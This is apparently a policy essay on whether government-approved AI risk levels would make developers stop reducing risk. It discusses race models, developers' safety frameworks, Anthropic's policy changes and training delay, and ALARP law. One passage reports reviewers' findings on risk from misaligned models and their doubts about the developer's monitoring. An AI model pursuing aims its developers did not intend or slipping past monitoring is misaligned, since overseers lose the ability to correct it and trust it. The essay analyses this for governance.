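Fear of disaster can also slow a race between developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A government limit could help in that middle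 range by giving each firm a reason to expect restraint from the other.

The firms in this model consider only their own lost profits, so they would hold back more readily if they also cared about everyone else. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival notices. An approved risk level that applied only to released AI models would not solve that problem.

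In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race game chose between safe and unsafe ways to advance. They responded to what their opponents had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game is very different from a company with a board and lawyers, but the result suggests that a trailing developer is the most likely to use up its safety margin.

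But competition can also make developers more willing to accept rules. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support common limits because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A tighter limit that binds every developer doesn't make any of them fall behind the others. This should weaken the ratchet effect, as long as the regulator sets one limit for the whole industry.

### Pressure from staff and the public

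The pulp mills that did best had watchful neighbours and committed managers, and AI developers have more of both than small trucking firms do. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Developers compete fiercely for top researchers, and Arbel thinks a reputation for safety work could help attract them. A company that only met the approved level might lose people to one that reduced risk further.

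But the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, rather than asking their own employers to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff who believe this may press for a stricter common limit while accepting that their own company will do no more than meet the current one.

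Pressure to reduce risk also tends to follow visible events. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a breach at the AI company Hugging Face was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause model training. People can't feel the difference between a 0.02% and a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, so they are less likely to press a company to make that reduction. Government approval might reduce the pressure further by giving the company an easy answer to critics who think it should do more.

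### Safety research that rivals can copy

Arbel also points out that a company that publishes a better safety technique pays to develop it, while its competitors can use it for free. Suppose a research project costs $60 million and would save each of three developers $35 million, the cost of halving risk once in the worked example. The project would save the three developers $105 million in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $25 million.

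Keeping the technique secret would still save that developer only $35 million. The developer might gain customers if they cared about safety, but the other two developers' models would stay more dangerous than necessary. A developer that already has the technique has good reason to give it away, because a rival's catastrophe could ruin that developer too. But a developer has much less reason to pay for the research in the first place, especially if it can wait for someone else to do so.

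Growing AI capabilities slightly strengthen the incentive to reduce risk. A developer that expects its next models to exceed the risk limit has to find new safeguards, while the companies that bought scrubbers did not. But the developer will look first for safeguards that get its next model approved, so research into whether anyone could safely control a far more capable system may go unfunded even while total safety spending rises.

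### When rules on a developer's customers backfire

A developer can also leave safety work to the companies that adapt its models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, shows how a weak rule can encourage this. Their model has two players, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. The government first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The developer then invests in the AI's safety and performance, and the specialist builds on the result and brings it to market. They share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance. Either can decline to take part if it would lose money.

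In the simplest version, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the two players split equally, and adding safety costs each player the square of the amount it adds. The table shows the level of safety the formulas give under different rules.

| Minimum level of safety | Developer provides | Finished product has |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 |
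| 0.4 for the developer only | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 |

With no rule, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25, so the finished product already exceeds a minimum of 0.4. If a rule requires the specialist to reach 0.4, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must meet the minimum whatever the developer does. The product is then less safe than it would be without the rule. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue as a result, but saves 0.0625 in costs.

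In this version, a minimum for the specialist backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one improves safety. Minimums for both players can also backfire if they fall mainly on the specialist. A minimum for the developer alone never backfires, because the developer can't pass that duty on. Well-chosen minimums for both players can leave both better off, as in the last row of the table, because each can count on the other to do its share.

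Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever costs follow a quadratic formula like this one and each player would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. They also assume that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply and, in the proofs, that there is only one specialist. They assume too that the specialist can't make the model less safe, but in practice, adapting a model can weaken its safeguards.

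Tsoy reaches a different result from Laufer and colleagues, using a model in which several specialists compete. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below what the market already provides has no effect, and a stricter one never reduces investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which assumes quadratic costs and omits competition and bargaining between the firms. The specialists in Tsoy's model already make up any shortfall until safety reaches a level that suits them, so a weak minimum gives the developer nothing new to exploit. The developer may still invest too little, because its fees don't capture the full benefit of its safety work.

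Both models therefore give reasons to regulate the developer directly, as most proposals for approved levels would. The models are less informative about catastrophes. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, and in Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule backfires only if the market already pays for some safety. If customers pay nothing to make a pandemic less likely, there is no voluntary effort for a weak rule to displace.

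## How have AI developers behaved around the risk lines they already have?

Frontier developers have had published risk lines since September 2023, when Anthropic released the first safety framework, but they set most of those lines themselves. Their behavior is therefore only indirect evidence of what they would do under a government-approved level. A company that sets its own line can also change it, and until recently it faced no specific penalty in the United States for crossing it. California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

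Developers have sometimes done more than their own policies required. They have also promised much less than they could have, and some have rewritten a policy that had become hard to follow.

### Stronger safeguards before the tests were finished

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which are stronger safeguards against theft of the model and its use in making weapons. The company had not yet established that the model had reached the capability threshold at which its policy required them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) recounts Anthropic's explanation that capability tests are "inherently challenging" and take longer to settle as a model nears a threshold.

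Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed the line and treated it as if it had, although a developer that assesses its own models can use such uncertainty to justify a low estimate. Paper mills keep a similar safety margin. This isn't quite evidence that a developer will keep reducing risk once it knows it is below a threshold, because Anthropic didn't know whether it was. The choice probably also suited the company commercially, since adding the safeguards let it release the model without waiting to find out.

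### The training run that Anthropic postponed

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model is a stronger case, because no law or published threshold appears to have required it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to make the model follow its developers' intentions more reliably.

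Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted Anthropic's training delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would extend the delay if necessary. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 100 employees were also moving to safety work. By contrast, OpenAI paused training earlier in the year after the breach at Hugging Face.

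However, the delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones them by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the underlying model slightly understates the effect, but even a somewhat larger figure would be a small fraction of six weeks.

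The length of the delay is a poor measure of what Anthropic said it was trying to do, though. If six weeks of work made the weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk considerably without slowing progress at all, but outsiders can't yet judge whether it reduced risk.

Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of each waiting period if it applied to every future model improvement.

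| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

On its own, Anthropic is doing at most about a quarter of what its chief executive wants the law to require of everyone, which is to be expected while its competitors are free to carry on.

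The delay may also have less flattering explanations. Amodei announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, as calls for new restrictions grew in Washington, and firms often improve their behavior when they face the threat of a new law. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year before. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay set the company back in a close race, even though it was still moving much faster than it had the previous year.

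Commenting on earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls and should use the extra time to build them.

### What twelve companies have promised

Safety frameworks show how much developers will promise when nobody specifies the content. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one.

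*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores all twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It supports each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

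| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A low score could mean that nobody yet knows how to meet the criterion. That may explain some of the weakness in risk analysis, where even the best commitments add up to only 39%. It doesn't explain the gap in governance, because at least one competitor had already made each of the better commitments. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Companies in other industries have had internal auditors for decades, so the twelve could have promised the same without new research.

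Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depended on undefined words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

The promises to stop are also weaker than they appear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety claims, compared the same companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight. But according to the SaferAI study, most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions like pausing development, and they don't make clear who has the final say. A developer could therefore reach its own risk line and continue without breaking its policy.

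The scores measure only written commitments, so a company with excellent safeguards scores badly if it hasn't promised to keep them. The benchmark is also demanding, and one of the study's authors had led its development.

Norwegian oil companies kept their risk criteria loose while their platforms became much safer. An AI developer may likewise see no advantage in promising more, even if it intends to do more. So although the study is good evidence that developers avoid binding themselves, it is weak evidence that they make little effort on safety.

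### A separate document for the law

When a law makes a company's promises enforceable, the company has another reason to promise less. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy cover many of the same subjects. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets out how the company grades its models' capabilities, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The company says much of this is based on practices it had followed for years under the voluntary policy.

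| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Published to comply with SB 53, which allows fines for violations |
| Main content | Plans for improving safety, regular risk reports, outside review, recommendations for the whole industry | Capability tiers, safeguards, security of model weights, response to incidents |
| Main criticism | Anthropic dropped its promise to slow or stop alone | Weaker than the voluntary policy, with nothing binding on models used only inside the company |

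Both criticisms come from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his exchange with Amodei. Amodei defended both documents, arguing that the company needed flexibility.

If Calvin is right, California can fine Anthropic only for breaking the less demanding set of promises. The company could abandon everything in its voluntary policy that goes further and still comply. Anthropic has kept the voluntary policy and continues to publish risk reports under it, so this isn't proof of a ceiling effect. But the document a state enforces may be a poor guide to how careful the developer is.

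SB 53 required little that was new. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

### Rewriting the policy

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable, with exceptions for when a competitor was less careful. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Calvin, it drops the commitment to stop alone.

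According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, Anthropic said its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. A company can't easily keep a promise to stop at a certain capability if it can't tell whether a model has reached it. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with public safety goals and grades its progress on them.

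*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. GovAI hoped other developers would copy the risk reports and published goals, but feared some would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its training run though no promise required it to, so giving up the commitment hadn't made the company unwilling to slow down. But Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long, and a government couldn't have relied on it to do so.

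Anthropic has also changed its policy more often. It published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026, according to its own list of versions. Frequent revision can be sensible when the technology changes quickly. The SaferAI study found that several companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell weakening from legitimate adaptation when a company doesn't explain its changes.

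### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some developers have written in advance that they may relax their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. Williams and colleagues found that at least six frameworks compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models, openly or by implication.

| Developer | What its framework allowed or measured in October 2025 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer has passed, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then call for US regulation. | The added risk would be "small" |
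| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival's highly capable model lacks comparable ones and overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. | The rival's model limits how far OpenAI can reduce risk |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust its security if public models with weaker security can do much the same things | None given |
| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if the harm would not happen without "this particular model" | None given |
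| Microsoft | Compares a model with other available tools, including models that anyone can download | None given |
| Amazon | Looks for help beyond what public research and existing tools provide | None given |

Anthropic broadened its version of these clauses in October 2024. Its 2023 policy had allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Version 3.0 of the policy still has an appendix on competitors. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it deleted that line in September.

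The argument for these clauses is reasonable when a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, because strict safeguards on a developer's own model then cost money and prevent little harm. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a developer can tell when this is true. The developer has to know how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, and developers find both hard to judge even for their own models.

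Total risk can also rise when both judgements are correct. Accidents such as harmful medical advice become more frequent as more people use poorly protected models. Attackers can combine two models with different strengths to do what neither model could do alone.

Small concessions can accumulate too. If developers take turns accepting 10% increases in total risk because each seems too small to matter, the total more than doubles after eight increases. Risk would then drift upward even without a government-approved level, as each developer followed the least careful one. Williams and colleagues say that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards on the grounds that a competitor had killed more people.

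A government limit that bound every developer would remove much of the reason for these clauses. But a government could also write the same comparison into law. The EU's Code of Practice appears to let developers compare their security with that of openly available models, and Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether they may do the same for other safeguards. (All these clauses are permissions, and a developer that has one hasn't necessarily used it.)

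### Changing the comparison or the test

Changing what a model is compared with can change whether it meets a risk threshold, even if the threshold's wording stays the same. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Microsoft and Amazon compare their models' help with what is available now.

Suppose a novice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, 4 in 1,000 with the best models already on the market, and 5 in 1,000 with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as it was in 2021, but only 25% more likely than it is with current models. A developer could reasonably call the first increase "meaningful" but not the second. If each new model is compared only with the best models already on the market, a series of releases can raise the chance many times over without any single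 model crossing the threshold.

The thresholds and tests also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. These updates make the report's findings harder to compare with those in the previous report, though they don't necessarily loosen the thresholds. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company's best tests of AI research ability had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

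When measurements can't settle whether a model has crossed a risk line, people have to use judgement, and informed people can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

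### When risk is low because the model can't do much

A low-risk finding doesn't necessarily mean that a developer's safeguards work. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the part of the report on this risk for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and only to a lesser extent because of safeguards or alignment training.

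Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Low risk would count the same toward an approved level whether it came from safeguards or from a model that isn't very dangerous. Suppose a model would pose a yearly risk of 0.01% without safeguards, and the government approves 0.01%. The developer passes without having shown that it can reduce risk. If its next model is ten times as dangerous, it has to remove 90% of the risk to meet the same level, and its earlier approval is no evidence that it can. A developer that is far below the limit only because its model isn't very dangerous is more like a factory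 with a loose permit than one that chose to do more than its permit required.

Safeguards can also be weaker than the developer believes. According to the security blog, Anthropic changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one after disclosing that it had missed a gap in its automatic filters for eleven months. The earlier rating had been too favourable, though nobody had deliberately chosen convenient assumptions.

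Outside review has corrected some of these judgements. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its finding of "very low" risk from automated research, and expected the company to revise it. But the reviewers depend on the company's permission. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it didn't remove anything. Anthropic gave the evaluators much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

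### How state approval would differ

A developer can't rewrite a government's limit the way it can rewrite its own policy, but it can lobby for changes. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have replaced significant parts of state law, and critics thought it would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better, and in November he wrote that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

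None of these cases shows how official approval would affect a developer's caution. Anthropic delayed its training run because it judged its alignment and security measures inadequate for the next model. If a government had already certified those measures as adequate, Amodei might have found it harder to justify the delay to the company's new shareholders, or he might have delayed anyway. The cases also can't show the effect of a compliance defence, because meeting a threshold it wrote for itself doesn't protect a company from lawsuits.

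Most of the detailed evidence also concerns one company, Anthropic. It publishes long risk reports, lets outsiders criticise them and scored highest in the SaferAI study, so its failings and extra efforts are easier to see. A less open developer could be doing more or less than Anthropic without outsiders knowing.

SB 53 should eventually provide a better test, because Anthropic now has one policy that California can enforce and a voluntary one that it can't. If Anthropic cuts the voluntary policy back towards the enforceable one over the next few years, while its models become more dangerous, that will look like drifting. If it keeps strengthening the voluntary policy while the legal requirements stay the same, the legal minimum will not have stopped it from going further.

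## Can an approved level be written so that risk keeps falling?

Under British safety law, a company that meets every numerical risk limit may still have to do more, because its duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) continues below the limits. If an approved AI risk level came with the same duty, then on paper a developer could not stop reducing risk just because it had met the level.

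### The test of gross disproportion

The legal meaning of ALARP comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). The Court of Appeal had to decide whether securing the roof and walls of an underground roadway was reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner can leave a measure out only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even when the sacrifice outweighs its benefits.

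The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has guidance for its inspectors on applying the test. A company can count the cost of installing and running a measure, including lost production, but must subtract any savings. HSE doesn't consider whether the company can afford the measure, because it wants to treat competitors alike. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

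The company also has to prove its case. Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic (2003), in *Application of Risk Based Strategies to Workers Health and Safety Protection*, explain that the 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act makes employers show that they did everything reasonably practicable. This would suit AI, where a developer knows far better than any regulator what else it could have done. (Rimington used to run HSE, so the study's favourable verdict on the British system isn't neutral.)

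### How much a company has to spend

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE valued preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003, so the benefit from preventing deaths is

20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684.

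Preventing the injuries brings the total benefit to £9,283. HSE then multiplies this by a disproportion factor, which it thinks is unlikely to exceed 10 here. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. With a factor of 10, it would have to adopt a measure that cost £60,000 (6.5 times the benefit) but could refuse one that cost £200,000 (more than 21 times the benefit).

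No court has fixed the factor. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, starts from evidence given to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. That evidence suggested a factor of 10 for high risks. HSE thinks the factor should rise with the risk.

The same test applies to the hypothetical AI developer that stalled at a yearly risk of 0.01%. Each halving of the risk costs it about $35 million a year, and a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of harm.

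| Halving | Yearly risk afterwards | Expected harm prevented per year | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.005% | $500 million | 0.07 |
| 2nd | 0.0025% | $250 million | 0.14 |
| 3rd | 0.00125% | $125 million | 0.28 |
| 4th | 0.0006% | $63 million | 0.55 |
| 5th | 0.0003% | $31 million | 1.1 |
| 6th | 0.00016% | $16 million | 2.2 |
| 7th | 0.00008% | $8 million | 4.4 |
| 8th | 0.00004% | $4 million | 8.9 |
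| 9th | 0.00002% | $2 million | 18 |

The developer wouldn't voluntarily halve the risk even once. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require it to halve the risk four times, and an ALARP duty with a factor of 10 would require eight halvings.

A high factor also partly corrects for low risk estimates. Suppose the true risk is 0.01%, but the developer chooses favourable assumptions that shrink the estimate to 1/32 of that. The first halving then seems to prevent only $16 million of harm a year. It costs 2.2 times that much, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under a high factor the developer would still have to do it.

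### Where the duty weakens

British regulators sort risks into three bands: unacceptable at the top, tolerable in the middle if the company has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable, and broadly acceptable at the bottom. The bands come from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). HSE distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable". People who tolerate a risk live with it for its benefits but keep it under review and reduce it further when they can, whereas people who accept a risk take it more or less as it is.

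The bottom band brings back a stopping point, because ONR generally stops pressing for improvements there. ONR still insists that a low risk is "not a green light" to ignore the legal duty. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, went further for major chemical hazards. It assumed that if a company in the bottom band followed good practice, no extra measure was reasonably practicable, but the company should at least consider obvious and cheap ones.

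Good practice can also become a stopping point in the middle band. Inspectors usually compare what a company does with standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law, without calculating anything themselves. A company that meets these standards rarely has to weigh costs and benefits. Rimington and colleagues describe the aim as turning today's best practice into tomorrow's good practice. Yet HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* calls it a "fallacy" that ALARP means continually raising standards. If a few employers do better than good practice, inspectors shouldn't impose those employers' methods on others until HSE has evaluated the methods. An employer that has chosen a higher standard may also return to the ordinary one. British law thus permits some drifting, and whether standards rise depends heavily on the regulator.

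In SaferAI's study of twelve safety frameworks, the median company would have tripled its score by copying its competitors' best promises. An AI regulator could evaluate the promised practices and recognise the sound ones as good practice for everyone. Developers could also apply a new standard soon because they replace their models often, whereas HSE accepts that an old plant may not be worth upgrading to modern standards.

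However, the numerical bands may not suit some AI risks well. For nuclear security, ONR uses qualitative judgements about threats, targets and possible harm instead of this framework, because a thief or saboteur is an "intelligent adversary" who plans around the defences. People who steal a model's weights or use a model to build a weapon are also intelligent adversaries. A developer can still have a duty to take every reasonable precaution against them, but neither the developer nor a regulator could calculate the benefit of each precaution as HSE does for an explosion.

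### Britain and the Netherlands compared

If the duty to keep reducing risk after meeting a limit makes a large difference, Britain should be safer than a similar country that relies more on the limit itself. The Netherlands is a useful comparison because both countries calculate the risk of major industrial accidents and compare it with numerical criteria. Most of the British figures only guide inspectors, but the Dutch limit on the risk to an individual living near a plant is legally binding, and planners can draw it on a map. Rimington and colleagues add that Dutch officials may be more inclined to treat a calculated risk as an objective fact, while the British see it mainly as the product of a model and its assumptions.

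Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared the two systems. He warned that the same number doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in both countries, but was surprised to find that the resulting land use and levels of risk were "very similar". This is evidence against strong claims for ALARP, but the comparison doesn't isolate ALARP's effect, because the countries differ in many other ways and Dutch policy includes a similar duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably achievable".

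The Dutch duty seems to have done little to push risk below the legal limits. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, reports that plant owners were reluctant to reduce risks beyond what the law required. When a plant became safer, the area too dangerous for housing shrank, and builders could put homes closer to the plant. An owner who paid for the improvement therefore got neighbours who were more likely to notice the plant's noise and smoke. Towns had no reason to ask for safer plants and keep the land empty, because they would lose valuable building sites.

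Total risk can gradually rise this way even if no plant becomes less careful, for example when new factories move into an area with clean air. Similarly, if an AI developer halves the chance that its model causes an accident in any one place, customers may trust the model more and connect it to twice as many laboratories and power grids. A limit on the developer's total risk would account for this wider use, unlike a limit on the risk per use.

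### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

European medical-device law requires makers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which sounds stricter than ALARP. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, the European Commission interpreted this literally and in 2010 objected to an international standard that treated the phrase much like ALARP. The standard-setters then clarified that makers selling in Europe had to reduce every risk without considering costs.

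The organisations that certify devices complained that it was no longer clear when makers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised makers to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" safety measures as evidence that a maker had done everything possible, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino think the term means something close to current good practice. The duty had no stated stopping point, but in practice it seems to have required only the industry's normal standard while encouraging companies to hide how they had weighed the costs.

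The device regulation now defines the duty as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. The same qualification would be sensible for AI, because a model that refuses every question about viruses may be less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to terrorists.

The Commission's 2021 draft of Article 9 of the AI Act copied the phrase "as far as possible" but left out its definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable. They preferred the European Parliament's version, under which risks had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and companies could weigh safety measures against a system's benefits. They also wanted regulators and affected people to have a say in which risks are acceptable, because that is a value judgement.

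The final Article 9 is a compromise. It uses Parliament's wording to require companies to reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and development, but lawmakers dropped the word "reasonably" before "judged to be acceptable". The article covers only risks that a company can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. It doesn't set a number or mention gross disproportion, so companies and standards bodies will largely have to work out where the duty ends.

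Article 9 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a public benefit, and some used by the police. Frontier models themselves fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice for those models lets developers write their own acceptance criteria. If a company builds a frontier model into a recruitment tool, Article 9 covers the tool. Europe's more explicit duty to keep reducing risk therefore doesn't apply directly to the models most likely to cause a catastrophe.

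### Who looks for the next improvement

An ALARP test can only require measures that somebody has thought of. HSE's withdrawn guidance on chemical hazards summarized the duty as two questions for the company: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" A company that doesn't want to spend more can list few measures and avoid having to explain why it hasn't taken others. Evaluators of Norway's offshore rules found that teams often began listing improvements only after they had met the limit, when most changes had become too expensive.

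An AI developer could do the same by training a model first and asking afterwards what would make it safer. By then, switching to a different training method might mean starting again, and the developer could truthfully say that the cost was grossly disproportionate. To prevent this, the ALARP duty would have to begin before training, and people outside the development team should be able to add measures to the list. The SAFE AI draft in Congress proposes government evaluators inside AI companies, who could add measures if the developer had to answer each suggestion in writing.

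These evaluators would need considerable expertise. Rimington and colleagues write that an ALARP regulator must be technically competent enough to argue with companies, and free to use its judgement. Such a regulator can also make mistakes or grow too close to the companies it deals with. Rimington and colleagues record a complaint that the British system gives large firms too much influence, because they can contribute more easily to discussions about standards. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and they employ many of the people who understand them.

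### Tightening the limit on a timetable

A government could lower the approved level on dates it announces in advance. This avoids the ratchet effect and gives researchers a reason to work on safeguards that the current limit doesn't require.

Assessors would have to measure smaller and smaller risks. If their methods can't distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%, developers can meet the next limit by revising their assumptions. Developers could also lobby together for a delay, and a government would find it hard to refuse if all of them were about to miss the deadline.

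The timetable also needs an end, because if the limit in the example halved every year, the fifth halving would cost more than the harm it prevented. A government can't know in advance when that point will come, since safety research may make safeguards cheaper while more capable models make them harder to develop. Developers must do more work to meet even an unchanged limit as models become more dangerous, so a falling one could soon become impossible to meet. A timetable may work better for specific safeguards, such as protecting model weights against increasingly capable thieves, because inspectors can test these safeguards more directly than the probability of a catastrophe.

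### Publishing results below the limit

*Salmonella* results improved after chicken plants with mediocre results were publicly named, even among plants that already met the legal limit. The government took the samples itself and counted the same thing at every plant. A fair comparison of AI developers would also need the same assessors to use the same methods on every model.

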